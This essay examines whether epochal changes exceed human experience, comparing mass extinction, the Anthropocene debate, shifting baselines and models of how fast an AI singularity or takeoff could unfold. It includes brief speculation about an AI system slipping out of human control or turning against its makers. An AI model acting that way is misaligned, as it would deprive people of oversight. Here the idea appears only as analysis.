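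In 2023, the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that genera of land vertebrates were disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate, and that a sixth mass extinction was under way and threatened civilisation. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, tested this on a much wider range of life. Using the Red List, the international register of extinction risk, they found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of the 22,760 genera with at least one assessed species. About three-quarters had lived only on islands. The worst decades were the 1870s, the 1890s and the 1900s, and the rate has fallen since. In October 2025 they published a similar result for species, whose extinctions may have peaked a century ago, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025).

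This is good evidence against acceleration in the recorded extinction of genera, but weaker evidence about losses that nobody has recorded. The Red List covers 2,532 of some 89,000 insect genera. Wiens and Saban reply that groups with nearly complete coverage, such as amphibians, have also lost less than half a per cent of their genera, and that the list seems to over-represent insects already known to be extinct. Evidence from snails, whose shells remain after they die, suggests that the list misses more extinctions than this reply implies. *Extinction accounts*, a 2026 study of Polynesian tree snails, notes that shell collections point to at least twice as many mollusc extinctions as the Red List has. Losses of genera also lag behind losses of species, because a genus survives until its last species dies.

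Ceballos and Ehrlich reject the count of lost genera as the right test. In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* (2025), Ceballos called the dispute largely semantic, and Ehrlich argued that the survival of species means little if most insects are gone and each species survives only in a small population. Wiens thought climate change would likely eliminate 30 or 40 per cent of all species within a century, which he called devastating but about half of what a mass extinction requires. Both sides expect severe losses, but they disagree about whether the past 500 years are a guide to the next few centuries, and about whether to count surviving species or the abundance of living things. *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* (2024), a paper on the language of the debate, attributes part of the disagreement to vague terms.

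Even if people agreed on terms, those now alive might be unable to settle the question. Stuart Butchart of the conservation charity BirdLife International told CNN's Katie Hunt that mass extinctions take between tens of thousands and several million years, so it is extremely difficult to know whether the last few decades or centuries are the start of one (*New research, at odds with 2023 study*, 2025). *Extinction in the Anthropocene* (Ritchie, 2022) describes recent biodiversity losses as a biological annihilation when viewed on a short timescale and as one more crisis in the history of life when viewed on a long one.

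### The Anthropocene as epoch or event

Geologists faced a similar problem when deciding whether the Anthropocene was a formal epoch. An epoch needs a dated lower boundary, normally a level in one body of rock or sediment that geologists can match with deposits around the world. The Anthropocene Working Group proposed a boundary in the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario, where plutonium from hydrogen-bomb tests marks the year 1952. The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy rejected the proposal in early 2024 by 12 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions. Its chairman, Jan Zalasiewicz, disputed the vote's validity, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result.

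The voters did not deny that people have changed the planet. A common objection was that a boundary in 1952 would leave out farming, the clearing of forests and early industry. The proposed epoch was also 72 years old, less than one 80-year life. The Holocene, by far the shortest epoch on the official timescale, has lasted 11,700 years, or 146 lives.

In *The Anthropocene as an Event, not an Epoch* (2022), Philip Gibbard and colleagues proposed treating the Anthropocene as a geological event. An event in their sense needs no single starting date, because it can begin at different times in different places and grow stronger as it spreads, as human influence did. They compared the Anthropocene with the Great Oxidation Event, which geologists recognise without a formal boundary. Colin Waters and colleagues, who supported defining it as an epoch, objected that geological events are usually much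 briefer, and that such a broad category would merge the small effects of early farmers with the sharp global change of the twentieth century.

Geologists use "event" for something that left a recognisable trace in the rocks. It can be ash falling from one eruption or a change in the atmosphere that took 200 million years, and nobody has to have noticed it. Sewell's historical event, by contrast, requires people to recognise at the time that something notable is happening. Simon's epochal event has features of both. It can last as long as a geological event, but he defines it by a break that matters to human beings.

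That break makes Simon's position hard to combine with Gibbard's proposal. Gibbard's event starts with early farming, so it has the long processual history that Simon thinks the Anthropocene cannot have, because he sees it as unprecedented. Simon places the break at the point of no return in global warming. In his 2017 essay, he cites the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who holds that the discipline of history assumes a continuity of human experience across past, present and future. Simon argues that passing the point of no return would end that continuity.

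Simon and Gibbard's group are timing different things. The warming has built up over generations but might still cross a threshold within a few years, so Simon can defend a sudden break without denying the long build-up. He would need evidence that such a threshold exists for the climate as a whole, which the gradual rise in temperature so far doesn't provide. People also might not recognise the crossing when it happened.

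### What people notice within one life

In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly proposed an explanation for why people overlook slow losses. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts from smaller stocks. Each may judge the decline in its own time correctly, but nobody sees how far the stocks have fallen in total.

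Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested this idea in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply within living memory. For *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines among Fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), they asked 108 fishers from three generations which species and fishing sites had been depleted, and how much they had caught on their best day. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted sites as the youngest. On their best days, they had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish. Few of the young fishers knew that large fish had ever been common.

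Memory is unreliable, and fishers have a reputation for exaggerating. Older fishers have also had more days on which to make a record catch, so their records would be somewhat higher even if fish stocks had not changed. That is unlikely to account for a 25-fold gap, but interviews alone are not enough to separate real decline from exaggeration. Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore argued in 2009 that a proper test must compare people's memories with independent biological data. They also distinguished generational amnesia, in which the young never learn what the old knew, from personal amnesia, in which people forget the change they lived through and believe things were always as they are now. They found signs of both in a survey about birds in an English village.

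Scientific records can have shifting baselines too. Barnosky and colleagues point out that the mix of species people now regard as normal is already poor compared with conditions before human influence, which researchers know from fossils and ancient DNA. Fishers' memories and catch statistics don't go back that far.

Hans Blumenberg, a German philosopher, held that changes of epoch have no witnesses, and people have known most of these changes only in part. An early Neolithic farmer knew some fields and harvests, and a Gulf fisher knows a few decades of catches. Archaeologists and biologists later combined such parts into accounts of domestication or a collapse of fish stocks. Even industrialisation, which fitted into one long life, became known in English as the Industrial Revolution mainly through Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884.

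A fast event would still require such work. Anyone near the Yucatán 66 million years ago would have known at once that something terrible had happened, but not that three-quarters of all species would die out. Palaeontologists worked that out from fossils, which was possible only because some lineages survived, including the one that led to humans.

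## How fast a singularity would be

Nobody has observed a singularity, so claims about its speed rest on models, historical trends and, more recently, measurements of how much AI systems contribute to AI research. Most people who expect a singularity expect it to be quick, mainly because software is easy to copy. A human researcher needs more than two decades of education, whereas a company that has trained one AI system can run many copies at once and replace them all when it has a better version.

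In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how quickly AI could expand the research workforce. Their co-authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, this workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

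These figures make a speed-up plausible, but its size depends on how much the extra researchers would achieve and how long each improvement would take.

### A series of shorter and shorter steps

Suppose the first system that can do AI research takes T years to design its successor, and each later step takes k times as long as the one before. The total time is T + kT + k²T and so on. If k is below 1, this sum never exceeds T/(1 − k), however many steps there are. With T = 2 and k = 0.5, the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series takes 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 years. The tenth step takes about a day and a half, and the infinitely many steps after it take about another day and a half in total.

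*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses as an example a model of this kind that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If machines took over the research behind this trend, each doubling would also make the researchers twice as fast and so halve the time to the next doubling.

The total depends heavily on k. At k = 0.9 it is 20 years, and at k = 0.99 it is 200. At k = 1 every step takes two years, so the total has no limit, and above 1 each step takes longer than the last.

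Ord proves that capability can grow without bound by a fixed date only if the durations of the steps add up to a finite total and the improvements do not. If each step adds half as much capability as the one before, infinitely many steps add only twice as much as the first did, so capability stays bounded even if the total time is finite. No improvements, however large, can produce unbounded growth by a fixed date if the total time is infinite.

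Economists usually write the feedback as a differential equation. If A is the capability of AI systems, t is time, and c and p are positive constants, then

dA/dt = cA^p

Capability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, if p = 1, and more slowly than that if p is below 1. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite time, 1/((p − 1)cA₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level. With p = 2, A₀ = 1 and c = 0.25 per year, capability reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half years, and becomes infinite after four years. These are the same steps as in Solomonoff's example. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last, so a p above 1 corresponds to a k below 1.

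Whether p exceeds 1 depends on how research works. Ord and others start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The constant β is above 0, because ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them. L then grows in proportion to A, and p becomes 1 + λ − β. So growth is explosive if λ is greater than β, meaning that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, and much of the current debate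 is about whether it is above 1.

### Why nothing becomes infinite

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The model must stop being accurate by the date on which its curve becomes vertical. Computation needs energy and matter, and the solar system has a limited supply of both. Silicon chips and neural networks may also reach limits far below what physics allows. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

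The time each step takes would probably limit growth before any of these did. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose no step in the halving example can be shorter than three months. The first four steps still take two years, one year, six months and three months, but every later step takes three months too. If each new system is 50 per cent more capable than the last, capability then grows about fivefold a year. This exponential growth is very fast, but it doesn't become infinite at any date.

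In the course Ord finds plausible, people first drive exponential progress at the present rate, automation then shortens the steps until progress is exponential again at a much higher rate, and progress finally levels off. He thinks growth that is temporarily faster than exponential, without approaching infinity, is much more likely than the standard equation suggests.

The process could still be fast. Ord points out that even a tenfold speedup of the present trend would bring a decade of progress every year.

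### Extrapolating from the past

Others have tried to estimate the date or speed of a singularity without modelling AI. In 2000 Robin Hanson fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. In Hanson's model, the world economy has not yet reached this last rate because it is still a mixture of farming and industry. Growth was thus about 250 times faster in the farming mode than in the hunting mode, and about 140 times faster again in the industrial mode. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days.

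Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and estimates of output before written records are mostly guesses based on population. Hanson's pattern is a reason not to treat today's growth rates as a natural maximum, but it provides little evidence that a new growth mode will begin, or of when it would.

A bolder method fits a curve to milestones in "big history", which runs from the early universe to the present. The Russian researcher Alexander Panov took the number of years between one milestone and the next and divided one by it, which gives a rate in milestones per year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied this method to 27 milestones that Theodore Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had used in a chart. They start with the origin of the Milky Way and end with the internet. The best fit was

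rate = 2.054/(2029 − year)

with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For 1829 the formula gives roughly one milestone per century, and for the year 29 one per millennium. The curve is a hyperbola, not the exponential that Kurzweil describes, and it becomes infinite in 2029.

However, the choice of milestones can produce such a curve by itself. A numerator of about 2 means that each milestone comes roughly halfway between the previous one and the end date. Anyone who picks events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago will get this pattern, with a singularity at about the time of writing, whatever the real pace of change was. Modis's later milestones are spaced much like this, at 1,440, 539, 225, 100 and 50 years before his reference date of 2000. He also had to decide what counts as one milestone. His entry for 100 years ago combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and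 the aeroplane, and listing them separately would have made the rate around 1900 several times higher.

Korotayev stresses that Modis and Panov compiled their lists independently, in Geneva and Moscow, from different sources. Their independence guards against one person's taste, but both men looked back from about the same date, so their lists share the bias of Kurzweil's fifteen lists. The formula also implies four or five milestones on the scale of the Industrial Revolution between 2000 and 2026, and historians would struggle to agree on even two.

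An earlier hyperbolic forecast has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two thousand years and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, as people had fewer children. The curve had fitted the earlier estimates well, but it contained no information about what would end the trend.

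### Forecasts of takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified forecasts by how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the time between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expressed the speed of a takeoff as the skilled effort applied to improving a system divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. He considered a slow takeoff unlikely because, once the system supplies most of the effort itself, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. This argument assumes that difficulty does not rise as fast as effort, which is the comparison between β and λ in Jones's model.

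In a March 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought it plausible that better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, even if the number of chips stayed the same. Developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build. In a second report that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that a software explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but probably not more than ten years of progress.

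In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) added an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5 per cent of research in other sectors automated, the model reached a singularity within six years. The result depends on every gain feeding back immediately. With a fixed minimum delay, Ord's theorem rules out the singularity, though capability could still grow enormously in those six years.

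In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are mainly concerned with what would follow outside the AI companies. They argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, the twelve years between the first artificial satellite and the first Moon landing would shrink to about fourteen months. They expect the acceleration to be uneven, because laws and institutions would not speed up as much as technology.

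In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that its effects will unfold over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them take different lengths of time, and adoption can go only as fast as organisations and habits can change. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories around them.

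So far the evidence on adoption favours Narayanan and Kapoor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But an AI company does not have to wait for the rest of the economy, because its own staff use the newest systems first and most of their work is digital. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems get rapidly better at improving algorithms without improving as fast at most economically valuable work. AI might improve faster at coding and mathematics, for example, because computers can check the answers quickly. In that case, progress inside the laboratories could be faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if they are right about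 the wider economy.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also expects daily life to feel ordinary, but he thinks the takeoff has already begun. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* says that people soon take each new wonder for granted, and it describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That description fits an exponential, which has the same shape at every point, but not a curve with p above 1, where doubling times keep shrinking and people could notice the difference. If progress has felt much the same throughout, that is weak evidence that growth so far has been no faster than exponential. Altman also has a commercial interest in describing his company's technology as both momentous and safe to live with.

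Other developers have since made similar claims. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that leading figures in AI believed they had reached the singularity, which it defined as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This definition requires much less than greater-than-human intelligence. A research note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes similar confusion about "recursive self-improvement". Some people use the phrase for any feedback from a model to its successors. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that no longer needs people. By the loosest definition, computers have been improving themselves for decades, since engineers use them to design better chips.

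### The measurements of 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for a leading system in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours in early 2026. From 2022 to 2025, the horizon grew eightfold, then tenfold, then ninefold. This is extremely fast, but it is close to a steady exponential with a doubling time of about four months. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, so the pace did rise at some point, but Clark's figures do not show it still rising.

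It may no longer be possible to settle the question using the time horizon. METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by May 2026. Longer tasks would help, but Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never failed at this kind of computer work. The system might still be slow to learn or lack creativity, so the time horizon could become infinite without a singularity in the ordinary sense.

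Anthropic also tracks the share of its own research and development that AI systems carry out with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so some caution is needed. The company has also said it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Those two results are easy to reconcile. If machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the job would take 74 per cent of the original time, so work would proceed about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require automating half the work, and increasing it tenfold would require automating nine-tenths. The share of automated work can therefore grow very quickly while the pace barely changes, and most of the acceleration would come when almost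 all the work is automated.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback itself. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in the human workforce or in computing power. In their model, the answer depends on the product of three quantities:

- the returns to research effort
- the gain in research effort from more capable AI
- the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms

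Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, the capability gained from better algorithms, and the rise in research productivity from each extra point of capability. One calculation sets the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and puts the gain from better algorithms at about 6.5 points. Each extra point must then raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent (1/6.5).

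Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual productivity gain at 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive, and a 9 per cent gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. A 15 per cent gain per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

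Their verdict depends on a figure for returns, and other estimates of that figure are higher. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. With returns of 1.9, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 8 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. This does not show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because three subfields may not represent AI research as a whole and the fourfold survey answer is still doubtful, but the current estimates cannot rule it out.

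Chan and colleagues use the same range to estimate what would happen after full automation. If returns stayed that high and no bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The weakest part of this projection is the assumption that there are no bottlenecks. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on computers. The limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if larger models require proportionally larger experiments, though it might if small experiments remain informative. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say that the companies hold much of the data needed to settle the question. They also found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the process, though developers can improve a model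 after its main training without starting again.

A steady trend is only limited evidence that growth will not explode. The mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a threshold much like the critical mass in Yudkowsky's comparison. In the model, feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. Ord similarly concludes from his own equations that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will explode, because the outcome also depends on what happens at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

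Forecasts differ accordingly. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are closer than they look, because a system could build its successor no faster than people do.

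### Hours, years or decades

The durations that people quote for a singularity often measure different things.

| Forecast or model | What it times | Duration | Share of an 80-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | Human-level AI to AI far beyond it | Minutes to days | Under 0.1% |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation to a tenfold pace | About 1.5 years | 2% |
| Solomonoff's halving model | First step to infinity | 4 years | 5% |
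| Davidson and colleagues | Start of the simulation to a singularity | Under 6 years | Under 7.5% |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress | 10 years | 12.5% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Spread of AI's effects | Decades | 25% or more |

A takeoff lasting only hours would be faster than any other transformation of the planet except perhaps an asteroid impact. It would have to happen without new chips, long training runs or slow experiments. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such changes to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Nothing measured in 2026 rules out a takeoff of hours, but the known bottlenecks all make one less likely.

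A takeoff lasting years would still be far shorter than the slower epochal events. The domestication of cereals in south-western Asia took 500 to 1,000 times as long as a four-year takeoff would. Four years is about one parliamentary term, so a government would have time to notice what was happening and perhaps pass one law about it. The models with feedback mostly give durations of this order, although their assumptions about bottlenecks are generous.

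A singularity that took several decades would still be much faster than the domestication of cereals or most mass extinctions, but its speed would not set it apart from the other great changes of the industrial age. Britain industrialised within about one lifetime, and the steep rise in human pressure on the Earth system since 1950 has taken nearly as long. The case for calling such a singularity epochal would therefore have to rest on how deep the change was.

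Part of the contrast also comes from the choice of starting point. Takeoff is measured from when machines roughly reach human level, which leaves out all the work that got them there. The approach to a singularity has already lasted 75 years, almost a full lifetime, if it is counted from Turing's 1951 prediction. Domestication would also look much faster if archaeologists timed only its last stage.

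## What it means for an event to exceed human experience

An event could exceed human experience by happening too slowly or too fast. People might not notice species dying out over centuries, because too little changes within one lifetime. They might also miss an AI takeoff that took only hours, since so much would change before they could react.

The word "experience" is ambiguous too. German has a word for each of two meanings. *Erlebnis* is living through an event, and *Erfahrung*, the word in Koselleck's "space of experience", is what people have learned from the past. Anything that happens for the first time exceeds experience in the second sense. Nobody had walked on the Moon before July 1969, when two astronauts did so and experienced it in the first sense. A singularity would also be unprecedented, but that doesn't settle whether anyone could experience it in the first sense.

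An event can exceed what people can live through, or take in as they do, in at least six senses:

- It is too slow to notice if the change within one life is too small for people to perceive without records.
- It is too fast to follow if it is over, or past influencing, before people can work out what is happening.
- It is too large for any one viewpoint if no single observer can perceive more than a small part of it.
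- It is impossible to foresee if nobody could have known beforehand what it would bring.
- It is impossible to understand if people could not grasp it even afterwards, with plenty of time and good explanations.
- It leaves nobody to experience it if everyone who might have lived through it is gone once it is complete.

The claim that the singularity would exceed human experience can be meant in different senses. If it means that events would move too fast to follow, it is a forecast about the takeoff, and evidence about training times and slow experiments bears on it. If it means that people could not understand what was happening, it is a claim about minds and could hold even if the takeoff lasted fifty years. If it means that nobody would be left to experience the event, its truth depends mainly on what the new intelligence did.

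One of these claims can also be true without the others. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Traders did not know why as they watched, and regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation. The crash was too fast for people to follow, but they could understand it afterwards. Simon conflates two of the claims when he writes that whatever follows the point of no return is beyond human reasoning because people no longer control it. Astronomers cannot control eclipses, but they can predict them to the second. A machine outside human control would be beyond human reasoning only if its workings were also too hard for people to understand.

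### Whether changes of epoch have witnesses

Blumenberg's thesis that changes of epoch have no witnesses comes from *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg, 1983), his study of how the modern age emerged from the Middle Ages. *Der springende Punkt der Interpolation* (Zill, 2017) reconstructs his reasoning. Blumenberg thought that the boundary between epochs is imperceptible and that no striking date or event marks it. People attach it to Luther nailing up his theses because they like to see somebody making history, but closer examination doesn't support such pictures. In Blumenberg's view, people make history but not epochs, because an epoch results from countless actions interfering with one another, and nobody can trace it to a single act.

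A historian can still show that a threshold lies somewhere between two dates. Weidner, in *Transitions, Thresholds, Traditions*, describes the method as asking what happened when antiquity ended instead of what antiquity was. To locate the start of the modern age, Blumenberg compared two thinkers. Nicholas of Cusa, a cardinal, saw that a medieval system was under threat and was anxious to preserve it. Giordano Bruno, whom the Inquisition burned in Rome in 1600, looked back on that system in triumph, certain that he had left it behind. Neither man saw the threshold being crossed, so the historian has to infer the crossing by interpolating between them. According to the dates in Hoekema (2023), *The Epochenschwelle of ‘analogia entis’*, Nicholas died in 1464, 84 years before Bruno's birth, so even someone who lived to 80 could not have met both.

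Zill objects to the idea of interpolation. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature now and then can draw a curve through the readings because the patient had a temperature at every moment in between. Concepts don't change continuously. Nobody could say what the smallest unit of a shift in meaning would be, and Zill thinks the history of concepts is a series of separate events. If he is right, the decades between Nicholas and Bruno contain particular books and disputes, each of which had witnesses, even if none of them saw an epoch end.

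A singularity lasting only months would be a counterexample to part of Blumenberg's thesis. The same people would be alive before and after it, so one person could testify to both periods. The doctor's curve would also fit this case better than it fits the history of ideas, since evaluators can test AI systems every week and date the results.

Blumenberg's other reasons, however, don't depend on duration. A takeoff would involve many teams, training runs and decisions, and capability could rise without any point standing out as the threshold. People who lived both before and after the change might well be unable to say when it happened. A defender of Blumenberg could deny that a change with an obvious date is a change of epoch, but this would make his thesis true by definition and useless for judging a singularity. The thesis is more informative as a generalisation from slow changes, to which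 a fast one may be an exception.

People can also witness events without recognising them as a change of epoch. On 20 September 1792 a French revolutionary army stopped a Prussian-led invasion at Valmy. Goethe, who was travelling with the Prussians, claimed in his memoirs to have told his companions that evening that a new era of world history was beginning and that they could say they had been there. Jaurès (1901) believed him, and wrote in *Socialist History of the French Revolution* that Goethe immediately saw what the day meant, while the two French generals at first did not.

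But Goethe wrote this down thirty years later. The article *Goethe à Valmy et Christoph Friedrich Cotta* traces the sentence to Cotta, a German Jacobin and the brother of Goethe's publisher. Cotta's 1792 version did not include the words about having been there, so the claim to have witnessed the new era was added later.

Cotta still counts against the strongest reading of Blumenberg's thesis, because he announced the new era in the year it supposedly began. It is harder to say whether he recognised it or only hoped for it, because he supported the Revolution. The revolutionaries counted their years from September 1792, and Napoleon abandoned their calendar at the start of 1806. Blumenberg discusses two grander claims of this kind, that Christianity and modern philosophy were each an absolute beginning, and finds that neither survives historical analysis. People who sincerely believe they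 are present at the start of an age can be wrong, and so could the industry leaders who believed in August 2026 that they had reached the singularity.

People can also be slow to recognise events that are quick and close. Robin Wagner-Pacifici, a sociologist, quotes a graduate student living in New York in the spring of 2020. The student had followed the pandemic since the outbreak in Wuhan and had spent almost two weeks in quarantine without feeling that she was inside the event. Then she passed Elmhurst Hospital in Queens, saw masked patients queuing in silence for several blocks, and realised that she was at its centre. Wagner-Pacifici holds that people don't understand any event at first and mostly discover its new meanings in retrospect. Witnesses to a takeoff lasting months might understand it within a few years. They might also come to understand one that lasted hours, but probably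 too late to change the outcome.

### Things too large to imagine

An event can also exceed what people can imagine even when they know the relevant facts. The philosopher Günther Anders was for some time unable to write about the atomic bomb. He later made it the subject of the last chapter of his main work, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published in German in 1956. Pollman explains the book's central idea, the "Promethean discrepancy", in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*. In Anders's view, people's ability to make things has outgrown their ability to imagine the effects, respond to them with adequate feeling and take responsibility for them.

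Anders thought that these abilities have different ranges. A person can picture one death and grieve over it. People can also bomb hundreds of thousands, but, as he put it in a passage that Dawsey (2026) quotes, they cannot sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse. In a text excerpted on the website Aphelis, he describes those in command as just as incompetent as everyone else, since all of us are "unable to conceive what we can construct". In a paper available in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders, 1960), he called his contemporaries inverted utopians because, unlike utopians, they could make more than they could imagine.

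Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal if it is too weak to reach awareness and supraliminal if it is strong enough to notice. Anders used "supraliminal" differently, to describe the largest products of technology as too big to take in. He called the atomic bomb "historically supraliminal" because it could end history altogether, in which case it would not be an episode in history.

Some evidence supports his claim that feelings don't grow in proportion to numbers. In a survey published in 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Other surveys have found people more sensitive to numbers, so the failure is probably a matter of degree.

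Anders also thought that people could do something about it. *Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024) quotes him telling readers to have "the courage to be afraid" and to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger warrants. This advice makes sense only if practice can stretch the imagination. If it can, supraliminal events exceed what people usually experience, but not necessarily what they could learn to experience.

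The singularity fits this account less well than the bomb does. Physicists could calculate the bomb's blast, heat and fallout, so people had the information but lacked the imagination and feeling to grasp it. Before a singularity, they might lack the information too, and exercises in fear would not supply it. Compact's *Günther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* finds a closer parallel in the division of labour. Just as a pilot might destroy a city without really thinking about it, an engineer might deploy a model that turns against its makers.

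Timothy Morton's *Hyperobjects* (2013) attributes the problem to the things themselves rather than to people. Morton, a literary scholar and philosopher, defines a hyperobject as something massively spread out in time and space relative to humans. Examples include global warming and all the plutonium that people have made. The most common plutonium isotope in nuclear weapons has a half-life of about 24,100 years, or about 300 lifetimes of 80 years. A person caught in a storm can feel the rain, but nobody can perceive the whole climate at once.

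For Anders, people fall short of something they have made, whereas Morton's hyperobjects, which include the solar system, need not be made by people or kill anyone. A single nuclear explosion is small for a hyperobject because it ends quickly and destroys only one city, but Anders thinks its victims are already more than anybody can mourn. Morton also dates the end of the world, in the sense of a stable background to human life, to April 1784, when James Watt patented a steam engine, and again to the first atomic test in 1945. The earlier date fits Blumenberg's thesis very well, because nobody in 1784 could have noticed that the world in this sense was ending.

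However, being too large for one viewpoint is a fairly weak limit. Climate scientists combine readings from thousands of stations and learn far more about warming than anyone could by feeling it. Whether a singularity would be a hyperobject depends on how widely the new intelligence is spread. One system in one data centre would not be a hyperobject, but millions of copies on computers around the world might be. People could then combine their observations, as climate scientists do, if they had time and could make sense of them.

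### Not knowing beforehand

Vinge's singularity is above all unforeseeable. In one respect, so is any future that depends on new knowledge. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will later discover, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. Since discoveries help shape history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. If Popper is right, the world after the transistor was invented was also unforeseeable, yet billions of people have experienced it.

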